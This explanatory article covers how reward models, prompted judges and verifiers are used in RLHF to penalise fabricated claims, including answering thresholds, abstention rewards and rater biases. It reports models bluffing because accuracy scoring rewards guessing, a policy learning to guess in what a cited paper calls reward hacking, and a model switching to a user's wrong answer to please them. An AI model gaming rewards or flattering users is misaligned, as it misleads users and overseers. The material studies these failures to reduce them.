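# Penalising fabricated facts with reward models in RLHF, and how far the judge models can be trusted

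## How reward models work and what counts as a fabricated claim

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It can state an invented birth date, book title or quotation as fluently as a real one. Researchers mostly call this hallucination. One remedy is to score the model's answers during training and lower the score for invented claims. People cannot check millions of answers by hand, so a second model usually does the scoring, and its factual mistakes become part of the training.

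That training comes late in the making of a chatbot. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the process usually starts with pretraining on a large body of text, which produces a next-word predictor. Running the predictor repeatedly gives a first crude chatbot, the base model. Post-training then refines the base model with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The notes list fewer hallucinations as an important goal of post-training.

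### Learning from people's choices

The best-known description of RLHF is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF itself came next, in three steps.

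1. People compare answers. Contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and training pushes the number for the answer people preferred above the number for the one they passed over.
3. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

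Left alone, the third step tends to go wrong, because a policy can find answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for drifting away from the imitation-trained model where the policy started. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy earned

reward(x, y) − β · log [ P_policy(y given x) / P_start(y given x) ]

with β set to 0.02. Suppose the policy has become a hundred times likelier to give some answer than the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the charge comes to roughly 0.09 points of reward. That is a light leash, and some later work does without it.

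In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the others. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve. But these figures measure agreement with preferences, so a reward model could match them and still score a confident invention above an honest "I don't know" if people tended to pick the invention. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

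Three algorithms come up constantly in this field.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which InstructGPT used, compares each answer's reward with the reward that another network, the value model, predicted. It then makes the tokens in that answer more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

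*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy. As Li and Ng explain in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), it samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers that earned 1 get +1 and those that earned 0 get −1. If all four earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

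*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model or sampling loop. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an MIT CSAIL talk by one of DPO's proposers, describes the method as simpler, less computationally demanding and potentially more stable, and lists better factuality among its uses.

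### Reward models, prompted judges and verifiers

Any model whose verdict becomes a reward or a grade acts as a judge. What matters for facts is where the judge gets them.

An InstructGPT-style reward model scores an answer using only the prompt, the answer and what it learned in training, without reference documents. If the people who compared answers could not check a date, their choices carry no information about whether the date was right, and the reward model can only learn from whatever did influence them.

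A prompted judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt and no special training on comparisons. Developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. Its facts come from its own pretraining, so it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy.

A verifier checks a response against a reference answer or documents from a search. It can be a few lines of code that compare two strings, or a prompted language model. A prompted model counts as a verifier, rather than a prompted judge, if it is given a source to check against.

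Recent published methods for penalising factual errors rely heavily on verifiers. *TruthRL* (2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as using a verifier to mark each prediction correct or incorrect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used an exact-match rule for short answers. For long answers, they had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extract the separate claims and check each against documents. For general-knowledge questions, the policy never saw those documents. The same model, acting as a plain prompted judge, also marked down garbled or repetitive text. Their version of GRPO, like some others, has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and Ng scored individual sentences of the policy's reasoning. A language model gave a sentence +1 if the evidence supported it, −1 if the evidence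 contradicted it, and 0 if the evidence had no bearing on it, as with "Wait".

Checking claims against a reference requires an answer key or a relevant document. When neither is available, a reward model or a prompted judge does the scoring.

### What counts as fabrication

A fabricated claim is a specific statement that the model presents as fact but has no basis for. "It may have been 1987, but I'm not sure" is not a fabricated claim, because it does not present the year as fact. Neither is an invented birthplace for a villain in a short story the user asked for, because readers understand that it is fiction.

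The word "hallucination" has a broader meaning than this, and different papers divide it differently. Wang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for errors against a text that the user supplied and "extrinsic" for errors that come from the model's own flawed knowledge. For example, if a summary of a news article adds the mayor's age and the article never mentions it, the summary has departed from its source even if the age is correct. A judge can catch this by reading the article. Catching a wrong age in an answer that the model gave from memory is harder, because the judge has to know the mayor's age or look it up.

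Whether the model had learned the relevant fact matters at least as much for training. In the table below, the rows divide answers by whether the model had learned the fact, and the columns by whether the answer is true.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knew** | A user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris". | The model reliably gives Canberra as Australia's capital, but switches to Sydney when a user insists on it. |
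| **The model did not know** | A user asks for the birth month of a little-known village baker. The model states "March", and by luck that is correct. | The model states "March", and the baker's birthday is in October. |

By the definition above, both cells in the bottom row are fabrications, because the model had no basis for "March" in either case. The Sydney answer is false and harmful, but it is a different failure, since the model had the right answer available. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this failure in real models, which pick a clearly incorrect answer to please a user despite being aware of the error.

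A judge that checks only whether an answer is true scores a lucky guess of "March" the same as "Paris", and an unlucky guess of "March" the same as "Sydney". Over many questions, a policy that guesses birth months will be wrong more often than right. Whether that stops it guessing depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised relative to "I don't know".

Researchers can't observe the rows directly either, so they estimate them from the model's behaviour. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before the new training and as unknown otherwise. This simple method treats any correct answer as knowledge, so a lucky guess lands in the top row. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked each question 20 times with varying examples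 in the prompt. They kept only the facts that the model got right every time or never, and excluded the two grades in between. Repetition rules out most lucky guesses, but it is less effective at detecting answers that the model knows but fails to produce. Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies in which models encode more knowledge than they express.

### What InstructGPT showed about fabrication

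The first widely quoted figures on RLHF and fabrication come from tasks such as summarising a passage, where the output should contain only information from the input. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on these tasks, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained both to imitate good answers and to maximise a reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this large drop came from the reward.

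Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models into repeating common myths, do separate the stages. Automatic graders scored each answer for truth and also for whether it told the reader anything. These are the percentages for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters:

| Training | True | True and informative | True, with instruction to decline unless certain | True and informative, with that instruction |
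|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| Imitation only | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed in | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

Imitation alone nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly moved the share that were both true and informative, so much of the gain came from answers with no content. RLHF raised both. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the RLHF model became even more truthful but much less useful. Oddly, the same instruction made the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT less truthful (last row). TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists myths, which is not quite the same as whether it declines to invent a fact such as a baker's birthday.

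Other measures got worse. On SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the F1 score (out of 100) fell from 57.7 after imitation to 43.7 after RLHF. Mixing pretraining text into the updates raised it to 59.9, still below GPT-3's 64.3. The finished model also accepted false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They had also told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation.

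Later evidence has not settled how RLHF affects hallucination. Li and Ng compared models before and after large-scale reasoning training, including DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and found higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after the training. Some of the reasoning models had only been trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the increase. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still calls RLHF's effect debated.

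### Why use reinforcement learning at all

Schulman, who was also an InstructGPT author, gave the classic argument for how fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. In another 2023 talk, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts. Fine-tuning on human answers teaches the model how to use that graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, a training example with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to state a fact it holds. If the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, an example with the correct title teaches the model to make up answers, even though the example is true. Training on wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold facts it holds.

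The person writing the examples cannot see which facts the model has learned, and no fixed set of examples would suit every model. *KARL* (2026) makes the same point about training sets full of "I don't know" answers, arguing that developers have to probe each model and relabel the data because the limits of knowledge differ between models.

Schulman thought a model could still learn phrases that express doubt through imitation, and learn when to use them through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the model for answering when it knows the fact and penalises it for answering when it doesn't. For this to work, the model needs some internal sign of whether it knows the fact, and Schulman believed that models have one, at least for simple questions. He was less confident about the judge. A reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers people will prefer,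 but it doesn't usefully measure how much more correct that answer is. The people ranking the answers often lack the information to check a claim, and they approve, in his words, "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Kaplan and colleagues tested part of Schulman's argument. They confirmed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts lowers accuracy on other facts that the model had known, by about 15 percentage points, while fine-tuning on known facts alone left it stable. Then they taught a model up to a million invented places, some with city-like names ("Bergadena") and others with random codes. If the harm came from learning to answer regardless of knowledge, both sets should have caused it equally. At a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes, which suggests that new facts overwrite similar old ones. But the experiment counted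 only errors on questions that the model used to get right. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model never could answer, so the result doesn't refute that part of it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with colleagues at OpenAI, Vempala argues that post-training usually rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, so a model never scores lower by guessing. He proposes +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for a mistake.

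## Setting the cost of a wrong answer against saying I don't know

Vempala's proposal does not specify how negative the score for a mistake should be. If the penalty is small, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" even when the answer is probably wrong, but if the penalty is large, the policy must be almost certain of its answer. Simple algebra gives the probability of being right above which answering has the higher expected score.

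### The answering threshold

Let a right answer earn c points, a wrong answer lose w points and an abstention earn a points, where a can be negative. If the policy has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p · c − (1 − p) · w

Answering pays when this is more than a. Rearranging gives

p > (a + w) / (c + w)

The answering threshold is the difference in reward between a wrong answer and an abstention, divided by the difference in reward between a wrong answer and a right one. If the reward for abstaining is halfway between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer, the threshold is one half.

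Published schemes set very different thresholds for answering rather than abstaining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares two schemes that differ only in the reward for abstaining. TruthRL uses a three-valued reward. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards right answers and refusals, and separately rewards the facts in the policy's reasoning.

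| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 experiment, first scheme | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Llama 2 experiment, second scheme | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| TruthRL | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| KnowRL, correctness part only | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0.67 |

In the first row an abstention earns the same as a mistake, so a policy never loses by guessing, however large the penalty looks.

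KnowRL's threshold is 0.67 only if the other parts of the reward are the same whether the policy answers or abstains. Those parts are up to one point for the share of statements in its reasoning that a verifier can support, and a point gained or lost for formatting. If reasoning that ends in an answer usually earned half a point more for supported statements, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. For example, rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer give a threshold of 0.75. Adding 3 to each and dividing by 4 gives rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0, with the same threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty for mistakes and a bonus for abstaining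 are therefore two ways of writing the same incentive. Under GRPO, the two versions also give the same training signal, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group. The scale does matter in a setup like InstructGPT's, which penalises drift from the starting model, because larger rewards outweigh that penalty more easily.

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. This ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers, because it is compatible with every confidence threshold between 0 and 1.

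### Guessing under one scheme, abstaining under the other

The Llama 2 experiment showed early on that these calculations carry over to training. Kang and colleagues used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and TriviaQA (trivia questions with short answers). The model could abstain by choosing an added fifth option, E, on MMLU or by replying "I don't know" on TriviaQA.

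They also estimated how unfamiliar each question was to the pretrained model. For TriviaQA they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU they measured how little probability the model gave to the correct letter. They then tested the trained policies on held-out questions.

On familiar questions, the policies from both schemes favoured the right answer. As questions became less familiar, the policy trained under the first scheme guessed more often, while the one trained under the second abstained more often.

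Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of averaging. A policy struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can learn the one response that earns the most on average across all of them. On a four-option question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so it earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. That is better than −3 and worse than 0, which matches what the policies did. On TriviaQA, a blind guess is almost never right, so under the first scheme it earns barely more than an abstention. The policy still guessed, perhaps because the rewards did little to discourage answering.

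The experiment compared only two schemes, so it shows which way the reward pushes a policy but not whether the switch comes at 0.6. It also leaves out partly familiar questions, although the paper acknowledges that many real questions are like this.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer (c = 1) and nothing for a wrong answer (w = 0) or for "I don't know" (a = 0), so the answering threshold is 0. A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

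Vempala made the full argument in a September 2025 preprint with Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when it was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher accuracy score. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that guesses.

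The preprint checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its grading instructions an abstention may score below a passable answer containing invented facts. Several of the other nine also use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a wrong guess as right and so reward guessing even more.

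Kalai and colleagues, in the later version of their paper published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On this set, o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains much more and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini still has slightly higher accuracy.

Learning more or searching the web won't eliminate the problem, according to OpenAI's summary of Vempala's work with its researchers, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. The preprint adds that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search gives no clear result. It also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always abstain. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never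 hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

These replies address whether models could stop guessing, and the benchmark survey shows that current scoring favours guessing. It is harder to say how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from this, because benchmarks influence which models and methods developers keep but are not the reward that trains the policy. The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with a verifier that rewards right answers and treats abstentions as failures.

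### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence target t and tell the model about it. With +1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", the threshold is w / (1 + w). Setting this equal to t gives a penalty of

w = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so one mistake cancels nine right answers. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

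Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Vempala and his co-authors add the proposal that each question's instructions state the penalty, in the main benchmarks as well as in specialised hallucination tests. They argue that a hidden penalty makes it impossible to agree on the best model. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure does well if a mistake loses 1 point and badly if it loses 3. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can do well in both cases by changing how often it abstains.

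Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The scores below are averages per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
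| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer judging it by accuracy would drop it. When the instructions state a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the check raises every score. It also helped when the instructions stated no penalty for mistakes, but under a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

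Just stating the penalty improved all four models' scores, most of all Grok 4's. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. This tested only prompting, so it doesn't show how well a policy would follow stated targets after training on them.

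Some objections to the remedy come from the people who proposed it. Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test with stated penalties is unlike ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, since a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Vempala and his co-authors accept this but argue that three categories are better than two. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without stated penalties could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious a mistake would be, though they say that assessing different harms is difficult.

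### What the rewards did in training

TruthRL puts the penalty into the training reward. Ren and colleagues compared it with their own method on two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, using 300 SimpleQA questions. With TruthRL, wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 78% to 61% and refusals rose from 20% to 38%. For Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, wrong answers fell from 76% to 56% and refusals rose from 21% to 42%. The share of right answers started at about 2% for both models and hardly changed, so refusals had mostly replaced wrong answers. When the researchers averaged over five sampled answers per question, the drops in wrong answers were smaller, at 12 and 10 percentage points.

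That is a real reduction, but these models can almost never answer a SimpleQA question correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, they would get the most reward by refusing nearly all of them. They still answered around 60% of the questions and got almost all of those wrong. The threshold determines which behaviour gets the most reward, but training can stop well short of that behaviour.

KnowRL had a similar result. With a reward of +1 for refusing, the DeepSeek model answered 58% of the questions wrongly and refused 41%. Ren and colleagues then changed the reward for refusing to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, and wrong answers rose to 79% while refusals fell to 20%. During that run, refusals first rose, then fell as the policy learned to guess. The paper calls this reward hacking, but the change had lowered the threshold of the correctness part from 0.67 to 0, so that part now rewarded guessing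 over refusing. The early rise in refusals is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the penalty for wrong answers, but refusals now received the same penalty, so the points for supported reasoning may have contributed.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, a, more systematically. They fixed the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the confidence threshold for answering is (a + 1) / 2. They trained two small models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, which is drawn from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as an option. In the table, each model's cells give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

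| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could easily be off by 10 points, but that is far too little to explain Granite's jump from 7% abstentions at a threshold of 0.375 to 78% at 0.5. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. A policy that couldn't distinguish the questions it was likely to get right would therefore answer everything at thresholds below 0.468 and refuse everything above it. Granite came close to doing this, though it kept some ability to distinguish them,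 since 15 of the 21 answers it still gave per hundred questions at 0.5 were right. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, which the paper's abstract counts as moderate, it refused everything.

Qwen changed more gradually. At the highest reward, it abstained on 41% of the questions, and 82% of the answers it gave were right, up from 71% before training.

Training the model to abstain was harder on open-ended questions. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, despite an instruction to answer only if certain. GRPO compared eight answers per problem, so if the abstentions were spread evenly, only about one group in 400 would contain one. That left GRPO with almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong, and abstained on none.

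Jha and colleagues therefore tried teaching abstention by imitation before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers in the training examples with "I don't know", then ran reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. On MATH, the resulting model gave 35% right answers and 26% wrong ones, and abstained on 39% of questions. It gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model, but its share of right answers was 11 points lower. Reinforcement learning alone, though, produced 31 points more right answers and only 8 points more wrong ones.

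Jha and colleagues also trained a version with "I don't know" only on questions that the model had got wrong. On MATH, this version did worse than the one with random labels, getting 21% right and 34% wrong. They suspect that it had too many examples of abstention, since about 60% of the model's answers were "I don't know" before reinforcement learning began. Kang and colleagues had found that targeted labels worked better when they trained Llama 2 by imitation alone. Labels on unfamiliar questions taught the model to abstain on such questions, while the same number placed at random taught it to abstain regardless of familiarity.

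The training a model gets before reinforcement learning could matter as much as the reward. With abstention worth 0 and a threshold of 0.5, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions after reinforcement learning alone, 73% when it was first trained with random labels, and 7% when it was first trained with labels on its own mistakes.

### High and low thresholds in use

The same formula can help to choose a threshold. If "I don't know" scores 0, the threshold is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right one. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry. Suppose the false claim does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The model should then answer only if it is more than 99% confident. For someone trying to remember a film title, a wrong suggestion wastes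 a few seconds and the right one is easy to recognise. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, the model should suggest a title whenever it is more than about 9% confident.

Refusing can also harm the user, because someone who has to act anyway may be better off with an uncertain answer than with none. This makes the score for abstaining, *a*, negative and lowers the confidence threshold for answering. In an exam with no deduction for mistakes, the candidate should always guess.

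Training Qwen with the highest abstention reward removed 17 wrong answers per hundred medical questions, but also about 17 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the untrained and trained models score almost the same, at 38.1 and 37.7 points per hundred questions. If it loses 3, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one 17.1. A student practising for the exam might prefer the untrained model, while a clinic relying on the answers would have good reason to prefer the trained one.

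A general chatbot serves both uses, but a fixed training reward sets one threshold for everybody. Even within one use, a single penalty treats all mistakes alike, although overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. A stated target would let the threshold change with the task. The target need not come from the user. Vempala and his co-authors also allow it to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When nobody states a target, the developer's choice of reward still sets the default threshold.

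## Training the reward model on human comparisons

People's choices between pairs of answers determine how much a reward model rewards a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Nobody sets these rewards directly. The choices therefore also set the answering threshold, usually without anyone having worked out what it is.

### What raters see and what they are told

Raters pick the better of two answers or rank a larger set. Every possible pair of answers in a ranking becomes a training pair, so InstructGPT's sets of four to nine answers produced between six and 36 pairs each.

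Raters' instructions about invented claims vary, and those for InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness first. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave different instructions to different groups. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be with it as a user. Another group checked answers against a list of possible errors and was told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters in this second group earned 60p per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers, checking both for every kind of error on the list and giving each an overall score.

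Developers can also build comparisons that target fabrication. A simple way is to take an answer with an invented claim, write a version without it, and label the second version as better. The rest of the text stays the same, so the reward model can't learn to predict the label from tone or layout. The hard part is finding the invented claims.

OpenAI used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to make GPT-4 hallucinate less, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text the user supplied. But the two models differ in much more than this data, so the gains don't show how much the data contributed. GPT-4 was also one of the graders in the tests on supplied texts.

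### From choices to scores

The usual training method assumes that each answer has a single score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the resulting loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, it is

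loss = −log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

where R is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

People don't always agree, and their disagreement limits the gap. Suppose a share q of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let g be A's score minus B's. The average loss is then

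−q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g)

Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = q. Solving for g gives

g = ln( q / (1 − q) )

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90% preference gives 2.20 and a 99% preference gives 4.60. Few pairs get enough ratings to measure q directly. The reward model in effect averages over pairs it represents similarly, so q is the share of those comparisons that went the same way.

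The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of −3 is not a penalty in itself. The policy is penalised for a fabricated claim only if another answer to the same prompt scores higher. The answering threshold also depends only on these differences.

Take a question about the year in which a little-known bridge opened. The policy can give the right year, give a wrong year, or reply that it isn't sure and name no year. Suppose raters prefer the right year to the hedged reply 90% of the time, and the hedged reply to the wrong year 60% of the time. The gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, so the right year scores about 2.60 points more than the wrong one. The threshold is the gap between hedged and wrong divided by the gap between right and wrong:

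0.405 / (0.405 + 2.197) ≈ 0.16

A clear majority of raters preferred an admission of doubt to a false date. Even so, the policy can expect a higher reward from the reward model for naming a year than for admitting doubt whenever it is more than about 16% sure of the year.

The table keeps the preference for right over hedged at 90% and varies how often raters prefer the hedged reply to the wrong year.

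| Hedged preferred to wrong | Gap | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 16% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 33% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 68% |
| 99.86% | 6.59 | 75% |

For the threshold to reach 75%, raters would have to choose the hedged reply over the wrong year 729 times out of 730. The threshold also rises if raters care less about getting an answer. If they preferred the right year to the hedged reply only 60% of the time, the threshold would reach 75% once they chose the hedged reply over the wrong year 77% of the time.

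The size of the penalty therefore reflects how consistently raters noticed an error. The seriousness of the error affects the penalty only if it changes their choices. If 60% of raters reject a wrong opening year for a bridge and 60% reject a wrong dose of a medicine, both mistakes lower the policy's reward by 0.41 points. An error that nobody could spot would carry no penalty. Raters would then prefer the wrong year to the hedged reply 90% of the time, just as they do the right year, and the policy would get the most reward by always naming a year.

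### What raters notice

Hosking and colleagues measured how much different errors affected people's overall scores. They collected human-written reference texts and answers from four language models for three tasks: how-to questions, product descriptions and news summaries. One group of raters marked errors, a separate group scored overall quality, and a regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting what was in the request lowered it much less. If raters treat "I don't know" like any other refusal, a reward model trained on such scores will favour an answer with an invented detail over one that admits not knowing.

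A second experiment varied the tone of the answers. The models received hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of answers | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
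|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By this measure, the crowd workers caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five writing styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also don't claim to be unbiased raters, but neither the small sample nor any bias is likely to explain a tenfold difference between their count and the crowd's. Cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

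Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This could mean that confidence impresses raters or that better answers sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell which.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preference datasets used to train models. They also ran a trivia game that suggests why people accept false statements when they are stated plainly. Twenty-five participants saw questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when its opening expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied just as often on a plain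 "The answer is..." as on openings that expressed certainty, and fabricated claims usually take this plain form. The participants weren't rating answers for training, but a rater with three minutes also has to decide what to check.

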